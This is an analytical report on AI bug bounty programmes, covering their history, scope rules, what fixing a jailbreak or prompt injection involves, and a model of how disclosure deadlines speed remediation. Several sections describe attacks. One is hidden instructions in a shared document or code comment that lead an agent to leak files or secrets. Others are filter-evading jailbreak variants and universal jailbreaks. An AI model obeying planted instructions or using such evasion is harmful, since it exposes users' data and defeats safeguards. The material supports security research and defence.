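# Bug Bounty Programmes for AI Systems: Effects on Remediation Speed and Engineering Capacity

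## How bug bounties work and how AI companies came to run them

A bug bounty programme is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. The programme's scope sets out which products and kinds of flaw it covers. The practice comes from ordinary software. Netscape launched a bounty in 1995 for the test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser, and most programmes since then have dealt with vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone break a security property, for instance by reading another user's data. AI companies have extended the offer, slowly and with many exclusions, to unsafe behaviour by the models themselves, such as a chatbot giving out instructions its developer forbids. In this report, "flaw" covers both vulnerabilities and unsafe model behaviour.

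Four parties matter in a bug bounty programme. The developer runs the system and is normally the only one who can repair it. Outside researchers look for flaws at their own expense, in the hope of a reward. Attackers want to use the same flaws and may find them independently or buy them from someone who has. The bounty platform is a company that manages submissions and payments for many developers. OpenAI uses Bugcrowd and Anthropic uses HackerOne, while Google and Microsoft take reports through their own sites.

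### One report, from receipt to publication

A hypothetical case shows the stages of a bug bounty. A researcher notices that changing one number in the web address of a chatbot's "saved chats" page brings up a stranger's conversations. This is an ordinary web vulnerability in an AI product. It doesn't involve the model's behaviour, which keeps the stages easy to tell apart.

She sends her report on Monday 2 March 2026, with the exact steps for repeating what she did, because a developer that cannot reproduce a flaw will usually not pay for it. Anthropic's security bounty policy requires reproducible steps for any reward and also asks for a working proof of concept. The developer acknowledges her report on 4 March. Triage follows, in which someone repeats the steps with two test accounts to confirm that the flaw is real, searches for earlier reports of it, checks that it is in scope and assigns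 a severity. The developer accepts the report on 9 March.

Many honest reports earn nothing, even when they correctly describe a real vulnerability. Anthropic pays only for the first of several matching reports, and it pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. In May 2026 it also told researchers that it was already working on a general fix for bypasses of the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent, and that it would probably close new reports of them as duplicates. Because one fix can resolve a dozen reports, and valid reports can go unpaid, the number of paid reports is at best a rough guide to the number of fixes.

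The accepted report goes to the engineers responsible for the page. They have other work, so they don't start on it until 16 March. By 23 March they have written a change that makes the server check whether the chats belong to the person requesting them. They test it for a week, since a mistake could lock users out of their own conversations, and deploy it everywhere on 30 March. Remediation time runs from the developer's receipt of a report to a fix working in the deployed system, so here it is 28 days. If the developer had started blocking accounts that request many such pages in a row on 5 March, that would not have ended the remediation time, because it would have been a mitigation, which makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing its cause.

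The developer pays the researcher on 8 April. Publication comes last because she has agreed to coordinated disclosure, under which the finder reports privately and waits to publish until there is a fix or an agreed date arrives. Programmes differ considerably in how long researchers must wait. Google announced in *Expanding Transparency* that it would automatically publish reports submitted to its main reward programme from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, once at least 30 days have passed since the fix and seven since the reward. Under that rule, the invented report would appear on 29 April at the earliest. Anthropic asks researchers to say nothing until they have its written confirmation, and it sets no date for giving one. Some researchers set their own disclosure deadline and publish on that date whether or not a fix exists. With a 90-day deadline, the invented report would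 have gone public on 31 May.

In this case, the first response came after two days, the decision after seven, the fix after 28 and the payment after 37. Programmes tend to quote the shorter intervals. When OpenAI opened its first bounty, Neowin's *OpenAI announces $20,000 cash prize for finding bugs in ChatGPT* (2023) reported, from the programme's page, that about 75% of submissions were accepted or rejected within roughly three hours. This shows fast triage but doesn't show how quickly OpenAI fixed the bugs. In its policy, Anthropic commits to only one interval, an acknowledgement within three business days. For repairs, it promises to act "promptly" and "to the extent feasible", without giving a number.

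Time to payment can make a developer look faster or slower at fixing a flaw than it was. In the invented case, a developer that paid on acceptance would have recorded a time to payment of seven days, even though strangers' chats stayed exposed for three more weeks. The developer that paid on 8 April looks slower than it was, because users had been safe since 30 March.

### Bounties, disclosure programmes, contracts and red teams

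A developer can also learn about flaws in its systems through a vulnerability disclosure programme, which accepts reports under stated rules but does not pay for them. Researchers get a channel for reporting and, usually, a promise that the developer will not sue, which is useful because probing another company's servers can look like a crime. Anthropic ran such a programme alongside its bounties until 7 May 2026, when it closed the programme to new submissions and directed researchers to the paid one instead (Anthropic, 2026).

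In a contracted security test, the developer hires a firm for an agreed job and pays for the work rather than for each finding. For example, OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) describes how the security firm SpecterOps stages simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. In internal red teaming, the developer's own staff act as the attackers. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) distinguishes red teams, which use internal resources to examine a system's risks, from bounties, which give unaffiliated people a formal way to raise concerns.

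Programmes do not always fit a single category. Anthropic's model safety bounty pays for each finding, as a bounty does, but the company chooses the participants and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement, much as it would with a contractor.

### From a 2020 proposal to standing programmes

Brundage and colleagues, a large group from AI companies, universities and research institutes, also made an early case for extending bounties to AI. They argued that people outside a developer had too little incentive to find and report bias and safety problems, and no formal process for doing so. Users who did find problems went to journalists or posted about them on social media. The group recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties".

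They did not assume that the software model would work unchanged for AI. Their list of unsolved problems included how to set rates, handle reports, deploy fixes and avoid perverse incentives, and they warned that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance. They also observed that a developer might sensibly pay for a report "even if there is no ready fix", because accurate documentation of a weakness is useful to users in itself. Everyone in the saved-chats case could assume that an accepted report would lead to a repair, but that assumption does not hold for some flaws in AI models.

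Twitter (2021) ran what it described as the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. It published the code of the model that chose how to crop pictures for previews, and invited people to demonstrate harms beyond those it had already found. Judges scored the entries against a rubric, and Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter’s decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) reported five cash prizes. The contest lasted a week, and Twitter kept it separate from its security bounty. Its information security organisation did not run the contest, and staff would close any bias report that arrived through the security channel.

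The programmes of 2023 stayed much closer to ordinary security work. OpenAI (2023) opened its bounty to the public in April, and participants found 14 flaws within 24 hours, according to *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023). The flaws were in accounts, servers and software. OpenAI said at the time that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023).

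Microsoft followed on 12 October with a programme for the AI features of its Bing search engine (Microsoft, 2023). Miyashita's *Introducing the Microsoft AI Bug Bounty Program featuring the AI-powered Bing experience* (2023) traced the programme to a research challenge for invited participants and a revision of how Microsoft rates the severity of AI vulnerabilities. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Debuts AI Bug-Bounty Program, Offers $15K* (2023) reported a minimum award of $2,000.

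Two weeks later, Google (2023) extended its existing reward programme to AI products, citing voluntary commitments it had made at the White House in July, which included encouraging outsiders to find and report problems in its AI systems. The programme covered some prompt injections, in which text planted in material a model reads makes it follow a third party's instructions. Google excluded jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce output its developer forbids, and directed reports of those to a separate feedback channel.

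Google launched a separate bug bounty programme for AI in October 2025. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) reports that Google had by then paid over $430,000 in total for AI-related issues. Google paid far more, over $12 million, for flaws of all kinds in 2022 alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that multipliers can raise the new programme's base reward by half, to a maximum of $30,000.

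Anthropic paid researchers to find jailbreaks. Its first bounty was invitation-only and rewarded safety flaws found in its public models, according to *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported plans for a new bounty on 8 August 2024. The article was not quite right that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. Unlike the earlier bounty, the new one had selected researchers attack a safeguard that Anthropic had not yet deployed. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden questions instead of one. Remediation time in the usual sense hardly applies to such a test, because no deployed system needs the fix.

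A second round, announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, also covered undeployed safeguards. By March 2026 the programme had become permanent and included live systems. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted researchers may report at any time and get free access to a model for testing, but may not publish a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it.

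OpenAI (2026) partly changed its position in March 2026, when it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that fall short of a security vulnerability, such as a prompt injection that hijacks a user's AI agent in at least half of attempts. Jailbreaks remained out of scope, though OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk. Its safety and security teams can pass reports between the two bounties, an arrangement Twitter had ruled out five years earlier. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that, to earn the top reward, a researcher must show a severe and consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps to address it. In May 2026, Anthropic replaced its disclosure programme with a paid security bounty that excludes model behaviour.

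| Programme | Opened | Who may take part | Top reward | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, bias challenge | 30 July 2021, for one week | Anyone with a HackerOne account | $3,500 | Twitter; Tech Brew |
| OpenAI, security | 11 April 2023 | The public | $20,000; $100,000 from March 2025 | OpenAI; OpenAI |
| Microsoft, AI in Bing | 12 October 2023 | Individuals aged 14 or over | $15,000 | Miyashita; Dark Reading |
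| Google, AI products | 26 October 2023 | The public | Varied with severity and target; $30,000 from October 2025 | Google; Infosecurity Magazine |
| Anthropic, model safety | 8 August 2024 | Researchers whom Anthropic selects from applicants | $15,000; $35,000 by March 2026 | Anthropic; Anthropic |
| OpenAI, safety | 25 March 2026 | The public, by application | $7,500 | OpenAI; SecurityWeek |
| Anthropic, security | 7 May 2026 | The public, except people under sanctions | No ceiling in the policy text | Anthropic |

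In spring 2026, OpenAI's maximum reward for a security flaw was more than thirteen times its maximum for a safety flaw, but these maximums are a poor guide to typical payouts. That spring, DIGIT found on Bugcrowd's pages that OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 417 reports in total, with an average payout of $590.95 over the previous three months. The first two rewards in the safety programme averaged $500.

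OpenAI raised its security bounties again on 2 November 2026. The base reward for a critical vulnerability in ChatGPT, the Codex programming tool or the developer platform now goes up to $30,000. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a headline figure of about $172,000, but Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* points out that this is a worked example of an exceptional finding with every bonus added, and that nobody had received that sum. Perhaps the more telling change is a 15% bonus for a reproducible demonstration, which OpenAI says helps staff understand a flaw and correct it sooner.

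That reasoning is plausible, but a quicker diagnosis shortens only the first part of the 28 days in the invented case. It remains to be shown whether outside reports, and the prospect of their publication, lead developers to fix more flaws and fix them earlier. Higher rewards may also attract more reports than a company's engineering capacity (what its team can triage, fix, test and deploy in a given time) allows. A researcher paid only for the first valid report of a flaw has different reasons from a salaried employee for choosing what to look for and when to stop. This could affect which flaws are found and which ones someone keeps pressing the developer to fix.

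## What counts as a bug, and as a fix, in an AI model

A report can lead to a fix only if the developer accepts it as a bug and has something to change in response. The saved-chats page clearly met both conditions, because showing one customer another's conversations is wrong and an engineer can add the missing check. The conditions are less clearly met when a chatbot explains how to pick a lock, though its developer would prefer it didn't. The developer may still consider the answer harmless, and even if it doesn't, no line of code contains the mistake.

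Under its security bounty, OpenAI credits the first person to report a vulnerability "that leads to a code or configuration change". It excludes model safety issues because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Its newer safety bounty is broader, but OpenAI will consider rewarding a report of a flaw outside the listed categories only if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

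### Software, learned behaviour and product design

A chatbot is a model plus a lot of ordinary software, including login pages, databases, and the code that passes text to the model and carries out the actions specified in its output. Faults in that software are familiar kinds of bugs. Engineers can find the cause, correct it, and check that the fault is gone.

Learned behaviour is harder to correct. A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Nobody writes a rule such as "refuse questions about nerve agents" into the weights, so an engineer has no faulty rule to look up and correct. Training produces a tendency to refuse, and a jailbreak is an input for which that tendency is too weak.

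A product has a design fault when its components all work as intended but together allow harm. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered the company's AI products until they got their own programme in October 2025, include an example from outside AI. An app lets people import their contacts to see which friends use it. If the app doesn't limit the number of lookups, a spammer can build a large database of users. Google calls such risks "often inherent to product features" and prefers to limit exploitation at scale rather than switch the feature off. It also warns that these reports can take longer to assess, because staff must work out how a real attack would fare against the existing defences.

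Developers and researchers can disagree about whether a design is faulty. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic considers the user who turned on the mode responsible for this. OpenAI rejects reports that ChatGPT can run Python code inside its sandbox, an isolated environment, because the feature is meant to do that.

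### What a developer can change

Developers can respond to a report in roughly six ways. They seldom publish how long each one takes, so the speeds in this table are rough estimates based on the work involved.

| Response | What changes | Usual speed | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change conventional code | The software around the model | Hours to weeks | May break features that relied on the old behaviour |
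| Change the system prompt | The standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation | Hours to days | Can alter answers on unrelated subjects |
| Update an input or output filter | A separate program, often a smaller model, that blocks suspicious text on its way in or out | Hours for one phrase, days to weeks for a retrained filter | Blocks some harmless requests |
| Remove a tool or permission | What the model can do, such as opening files or sending web requests | Hours to days | Users lose the function |
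| Retrain the model | The weights | Weeks to months, sometimes longer if the change waits for the next model release | Can weaken other abilities or bring back old flaws |
| Accept the risk | Nothing, or only the documentation | Immediate | Users remain exposed |

Editing the system prompt or adding a filter quickly changes what a model writes but leaves its weights unchanged, so a differently worded input can still bring out the underlying tendency. Removing a tool is also quick and can be thorough, but honest users lose the tool too. Retraining changes the underlying tendency, although nobody can be sure in advance by how much, or what else will change.

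Fixing bugs one at a time may not be enough in conventional code either, so Anthropic is working on a general fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt. If the company leaves each reported bypass open until that fix is ready, each report will take longer to remediate.

A report can still be useful if the developer accepts the risk instead of fixing it. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads only to a description of the risk in its documentation. This is a small version of Brundage and colleagues' suggestion to pay for reports that had no ready fix.

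### Blocking an example and fixing a flaw

The repair to the saved-chats page was complete because the new check depends on who owns the chats, so it works however the attacker phrases the request. A filter can't do that, because it has to estimate from the text alone whether a request is dangerous, and its developers can only train it on examples of dangerous and harmless text.

If staff add a reported jailbreak to those examples, the filter will probably block that prompt and close variants of it. It may still let through a Welsh translation, a version split across four messages, or one that replaces the suspicious words with a code. Google conceded in its 2024 review, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, that any model may have "an infinite number of possible jailbreaks" and that fully mitigating them "may be completely infeasible".

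A fix is complete if no variant of the reported attack can still cause the harm, and partial if some variants can. By that standard, most filter updates are partial fixes, or mitigations. They can still be valuable, for example if an attacker has to spend a week finding a working variant instead of copying a prompt from a forum. But a developer that closes the report once the original prompt stops working has not tested whether other variants still work.

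To find out what a filter update achieved, the developer has to test reworded attacks, run each of them many times and check that harmless requests still work. In an invented example, a jailbreak obtains forbidden biology answers in 50 of 100 attempts before the update and in none of 100 after it. Colleagues who don't know how the filter changed then write 20 new versions of the attack and run each one 50 times against both filters. These 1,000 attempts succeed 400 times against the old filter and 240 times against the new one. The team also sends 1,000 ordinary biology questions, such as a student might ask about vaccines, and the old filter blocks eight of them while the new one blocks 31. A developer that looked only at the first test would record a fix, even though the new versions of the attack lost only two-fifths of their success and the filter now blocks nearly four times as many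 harmless questions.

Repetition matters because a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an attack may fail many times before it succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an attack that works 1% of the time, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 37%. The team needs 299 attempts to bring that chance below 5%, while an attacker with a script can easily make thousands.

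The team should also keep its tests and rerun them whenever the model changes, because Google found that an issue "may disappear and reappear" as training changes. In their public bounty terms, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises researchers that it will run such tests before closing a report.

### Which flaws companies accept

Whether a developer considers a fix depends first on its scope rules. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined those rules at 264 companies with substantial AI products. They took the companies from nine product lists kept by the research firm Gartner, then searched bounty platforms, company websites and the standard files where websites list security contacts.

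One study found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36%. About 40% ran a bug bounty programme and 16% a vulnerability disclosure programme, while most of the others with a channel gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that provide models, 48% did so, and only 8% had no channel.

Piao and colleagues then counted how often the policies that mention AI place particular flaws in or out of scope.

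| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model or its details) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (a false answer) | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept a flaw when they can describe it as a breach of a security property, such as one customer reading another's data. They are much less willing to accept one described in terms of what the model wrote. The counts are too small for the exact ratios to mean much, but the contrast between the top and bottom of the table is hard to dismiss.

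The policies also give reasons for excluding flaws. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said the flaw could not be reproduced consistently, and four considered the risk low. GitHub, for example, accepts some low risks as "a security/usability trade-off". Only two companies said that they could not patch the flaw, which is surprisingly few given how prominently OpenAI makes that argument. These answers suggest that most exclusions rest on a judgement that the behaviour isn't a bug, rather than on the lack of a fix. I would not fully trust them, because a company that has no fix may find it more comfortable to write that there is no impact.

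A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI bugs. Piao and colleagues classed 115 companies as "silent" on AI, including the maker of the programming tool Cursor, which has patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. Their data end in August 2025, before Google's separate AI programme and OpenAI's safety bounty began.

Of the policies that mention AI, 65% give a timeline for responding to reports, compared with 31% of the others. However, a deadline for responding does not commit an organisation to a deadline for fixing the problem. OpenAI, for example, aims to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving a report, but commits to repairs only "in a timely manner".

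Companies seldom pay for reports of the kinds of flaws that most often reach the news. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies, yet only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The incident database probably exaggerates this gap because it draws heavily on media coverage, which may miss a data leak that was quietly patched.

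Under Google's rules, whether a flaw qualifies can depend on how it is described. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that the October 2025 programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. It accepts attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive information without the user's approval, and a prompt injection can do both. The two rules are compatible if Google judges an attack by its effect rather than its technique. Google's earlier rules made this distinction more plainly by accepting hidden injections that altered a victim's account and excluding jailbreaks in the researcher's own session.

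Google and OpenAI also consider whether the model adds to the harm already possible without it. Google's earlier rules excluded harmful answers already available online, and OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that return information "easily findable via search engines". Anthropic's public bounty excludes model behaviour, though the company provides an email address for reporting safety problems.

### A jailbreak that works half the time

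Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to give detailed instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen in about half of all attempts. Even triaging the report is difficult, because staff may not be able to reproduce the fault. Google found that a well-written report with a clear screen recording was sometimes not enough. Closely related models can respond differently to the same input, and so can a single model on two occasions. When an attempt to reproduce the fault fails, staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong or the fault appears only about once in a hundred tries. Google said it would explore ways to collect the technical details it needs while protecting users' privacy.

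OpenAI's safety bounty handles this uncertainty by setting a 50% success threshold for prompt injections. The announcement doesn't specify the number of attempts, which matters for borderline cases. If a triager stopped at ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% would have a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times and being wrongly rejected.

The threshold saves staff time, but it is a poor measure of danger. An injection that works one time in ten falls well below it. If an attacker planted that injection on a page that 10,000 agents read, it would still succeed against about 1,000 of them.

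The researcher's jailbreak might meet the threshold and still earn nothing, because OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the public programme. She would have to wait for a private campaign such as OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). That campaign offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to all ten of its biological and chemical questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. A prompt with an independent 50% chance of working on each question would succeed on all ten in a single pass only about once in 1,000 tries.

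Anthropic's model safety bounty also concentrates on universal jailbreaks, and its design addresses much of Google's case for excluding jailbreaks. Google objected that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess, and that staff struggle to identify duplicates. Anthropic measures impact by giving participants a set of harmful biological questions and grading the answers for detail and accuracy. It excludes many narrow variants by requiring a technique that works across many questions, although staff must still judge which techniques are new. Participants target Constitutional Classifiers, a filter system that Anthropic can update without retraining the main model.

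The organisation that pays for a bug report can't always fix the bug. 0DIN, an outside programme, offers $500 to $1,000 for jailbreaks of models from companies including Amazon and Anthropic, but only a model's developer can change the model.

The developer would probably respond to this researcher's prompt by updating a filter, and perhaps by adding new examples in a later round of training. It should record the prompt's success rate across many rewordings before and after the change. Labelling the bug "resolved" would be misleading if the rate had only fallen from 50% to 20%.

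### An injection that leaks a user's files

Here the developer has more places to intervene. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarise a document that a stranger has shared. The document contains hidden instructions to open the user's private files and send their contents to a web address. The theft succeeds only if the instructions reach the model, the model follows them, the agent has permission to open the files, and the software allows the data to be sent.

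A filter might catch the hidden text, and training might make the model less likely to follow it, but some variants of the text will still work. The developer can do better by changing conventional code so that an agent reading a stranger's document cannot open private files, or cannot send anything to an unapproved address. If the restriction covers every route out, rewording the hidden text won't get the files out. The leak is then completely fixed, although the model may still follow planted instructions. The restriction also makes the agent less useful to people who wanted it to combine a shared document with their own files.

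Prompt injection fits the scope rules comparatively well. OpenAI accepts it if it meets the 50% threshold, and Google accepts leaks of sensitive information. Anthropic's public policy doesn't mention it by name, but the company has paid for at least one such report. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan planted instructions in material that three programming agents read, such as comments and the titles of proposed code changes. The agents could not reliably tell his instructions from legitimate content, and he got them to reveal secrets.

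According to The Next Web, all three companies paid but published no advisory and assigned no CVE, a number that identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue. Without these records, outsiders have more difficulty counting fixes and measuring their speed. OpenAI assigns CVEs to technical vulnerabilities that outsiders report in its products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, so fixes for those may not appear in the catalogue.

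### A false answer

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a tax return is due on 31 March when the deadline was 31 January. The user may have to pay a fine, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all exclude ordinary false answers from their public bounties. Piao and colleagues quote Amazon's explanation that such issues have "no clear application security impact".

The developer may still have something to repair. If the chatbot searched a database and retrieved last year's guidance, an engineer can correct the database or the search. If the date came from the model's weights, the developer could add the right date to the system prompt, but this would correct only that fact. Retraining might reduce errors more widely, but the developer would have to measure the error rate over a large set of questions to find out, and the one error a user reported would barely affect that rate.

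OpenAI therefore sends these reports to a feedback form and says its researchers can use them to improve the model. Each report becomes one piece of data among many, so even if a later model gives the right date, the person who reported the error cannot know whether the report contributed, and nobody can calculate a meaningful remediation time.

A wrong output is easier to treat as a bug when a security decision depends on it. Under its earlier rules, Google accepted reports of inputs that reliably caused a security control to misclassify something, if an attacker could exploit the mistake. A model that calls a harmless program malware in an ordinary chat has given a false answer, but if an attacker can reliably make a malware scanner label a malicious program as safe, Google has a security flaw to repair and a specific test for the repair.

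## Why the prospect of publication can make developers fix sooner

A developer can accept that a reported bug is real, know how to fix it, and still put the work off. Its engineers have features to finish, and a flaw that only one outsider knows about will probably cause no harm soon. In the 1990s, researchers tired of waiting for software companies began to post vulnerabilities on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes before any patch existed. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between that practice and indefinite silence, and its disclosure deadline keeps some pressure on the developer.

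The case for deadlines rests on four premises:

1. While a flaw is secret, delay costs the developer little.
2. Publication makes delay more expensive, because attackers learn how to use the flaw and customers learn that they are exposed.
3. The developer can finish sooner by spending more, for example by taking engineers off other work.
4. The developer believes that the finder really will publish on the stated date.

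If all four hold, the developer will usually fix the flaw sooner to avoid the extra cost. Without that pressure, even a careful and honest developer may delay, because much of the harm from an open flaw falls on customers and strangers. A company that weighs only its own costs will tend to wait longer than is best for everyone.

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled this reasoning for ordinary software. A social planner, who counts everybody's losses, sets a protected period for the developer to work on a patch before the vulnerability becomes public. The developer then decides when to release the patch. The planner wants to hurry the developer without getting a much worse patch. Extensions of the model allow for users who don't install patches and users who can protect themselves with a workaround. Cavusoglu and co-authors published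 a related model in 2007. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) reports that this earlier model defines responsible disclosure as the policy that minimises society's total loss, and that grace periods in the model can have effects that aren't obvious, whether there is one developer or several.

### A deadline in numbers

A much simpler calculation shows how a deadline can speed up a fix and when it stops doing so. Suppose that fixing a flaw in *t* days costs the developer *k*/*t*, where *k* is larger for harder flaws, so halving the time doubles the cost. Suppose also that each day the flaw stays open in secret costs the developer 0.25, in the same units. The total cost is then *k*/*t* + 0.25*t*. Waiting one more day saves about *k*/*t*² on the work, so the developer waits until that saving falls to 0.25, at *t* = √(*k*/0.25).

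For a moderately hard flaw with *k* = 3,600, that is day 120. The developer spends 30 on the work and loses 30 to the delay.

Now suppose the finder will publish on day 90, and that publication adds 1 to the cost of each further day. On day 90, waiting another day would save the developer 3,600/90², or about 0.44. This is more than the 0.25 that a day costs before publication but less than the 1.25 that it costs afterwards, so the developer does best to fix the flaw on day 90. Its total cost rises only from 60 to 62.5, while users get the fix 30 days sooner and the flaw is never public while still unfixed.

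The result is much worse for a flaw with *k* = 36,000, which might represent one that needs retraining. Without planned publication, the developer would fix it at about day 379. With publication on day 90, the developer could still meet the deadline, but the work alone would cost 400. It does better to miss the deadline and finish at about day 170, which leaves the flaw public and unfixed for 80 days.

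| | *k* = 3,600 | *k* = 36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix if nobody publishes | Day 120 | Day 379 |
| Fix if the finder publishes on day 90 | Day 90 | Day 170 |
| Days public and open | 0 | 80 |
| Fix if the finder publishes on day 170 | Day 120 | Day 170 |
| Days public and open | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, a 90-day deadline has no effect when *k* is below 2,025, because the developer would finish sooner anyway. When *k* is between 2,025 and 10,125, the deadline makes the developer finish by day 90 instead of later. Above 10,125, the developer misses the deadline.

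In this example, the publication deadline brings the fix for the hard flaw forward from day 379 to day 170. Users are then exposed for 90 secret days and 80 public ones instead of 379 secret days, which leaves them better off only if a public day is less than about 3.6 times as dangerous as a secret one. Publication multiplies the developer's daily cost by five, and if it multiplies the danger to users by the same factor, the deadline harms them despite the earlier fix.

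A 170-day deadline would have produced the hard fix on the same day with no public exposure. But it would not have sped up the fix for the moderate flaw, which the developer would still have left until day 120. Ideally the finder would set a different deadline for each flaw, but only the developer knows how hard each repair is, and it has an incentive to exaggerate. A uniform deadline ignores differences in difficulty, but the developer can't extend it by exaggerating.

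Even an uncertain threat of publication can make a developer fix a flaw sooner. Suppose the developer must set its pace at the start. If it believes there is a one-in-ten chance that the finder will publish on day 90, it fixes the moderate flaw at about day 101. A one-in-five chance is just enough to bring the fix forward to day 90. This may be why even informal threats sometimes work, although the exact figures depend entirely on the invented costs.

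### What happened in ordinary software

The main evidence on whether disclosure speeds up repairs comes from software of the early 2000s. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues combined records from SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities, and CERT/CC, a coordination centre that passes reports to software developers. They estimated that disclosure made developers 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

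The 137% increase makes sense only as a rise in the patching rate, the chance that a developer that hasn't yet patched will do so in the next short interval. A probability of 60% can't rise by 137%. If the patching rate were 1% a day under secrecy, it would be about 2.4% a day after disclosure, and the average wait would fall from 100 days to 42. The later journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), also found that disclosure raised this rate.

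In the 2006 analysis, Arora and colleagues found that developers patched severe vulnerabilities faster, and that open-source developers patched faster than others. Developers were slower to patch vulnerabilities that CERT/CC hadn't handled. The researchers thought this might be because CERT/CC had good contacts and provided valuable technical analysis. If they are right, some of the benefit of coordinated disclosure comes from sending clear reports to the right person, and would exist without any threat of publication.

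Nobody assigned vulnerabilities to publication or secrecy at random, so the estimates depend on how well the statistical model accounts for differences between the two groups. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted how long disclosed and undisclosed vulnerabilities in the group's 2001–2003 data remained unpatched, and used the curves to question the popular belief in public pressure. Such raw comparisons can easily mislead. If researchers report the most dangerous vulnerabilities privately to the developer, and developers hurry to fix dangerous ones, private reporting will look faster than it is. The opposite error is possible if people tend to publish flaws that are easy to explain and fix. The regression results deserve more weight than the raw curves, but I wouldn't assume the 29-day figure applies to other products.

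The estimates also don't directly test the argument for deadlines. They concern publication that had already happened, while a deadline works because developers hope to avoid publication. In the invented example, publishing the moderate flaw immediately would lead to a fix on day 54, much sooner than under the 90-day deadline. Users would still be worse off, because the flaw would be public for all 54 days. A faster patch therefore doesn't by itself show that a disclosure policy is good for users.

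Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software from Google and other companies, provides better evidence of how developers respond to a deadline. It normally gives them 90 days to release a patch before it publishes the details of a vulnerability. If they release one in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing, so that users can install it. In February 2022 Project Zero reported that developers had fixed 351 of the 376 vulnerabilities (93%) it had sent them under the standard deadline between 2019 and 2021. Developers took an average of 52 days to fix a vulnerability in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Only one vulnerability that year remained unfixed after both the deadline and the 14-day extension that the team sometimes allows.

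These figures show that a strict deadline is workable for ordinary software. They don't show how much the deadline sped up repairs, because every developer in the sample faced it. The average was well below 90 days, which suggests that many repairs were easy enough to finish within 90 days even without the deadline. Developers also improved their systems for testing and shipping updates over those years.

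Public embarrassment can change organisations' behaviour even when no technical details are published. Gal-Or and colleagues cite a field quasi-experiment by Tang and Whinston (2020), in which publicly listing and ranking organisations with poor security reduced their negligence, and organisations not on the list also improved. Project Zero began a trial in July 2025 that relies on something similar. About a week after reporting a vulnerability, it announces the product and the date the deadline expires, but not how the vulnerability works.

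### Do the premises hold for AI systems?

These reasons apply best to the conventional software around a model. The developer of the saved-chats page from the earlier example would face angry customers and possibly regulators if the leak became public, and it could fix the page sooner by moving engineers on to it. There is no obvious reason why a deadline would affect how quickly a web vulnerability is fixed any differently at an AI company than at other companies.

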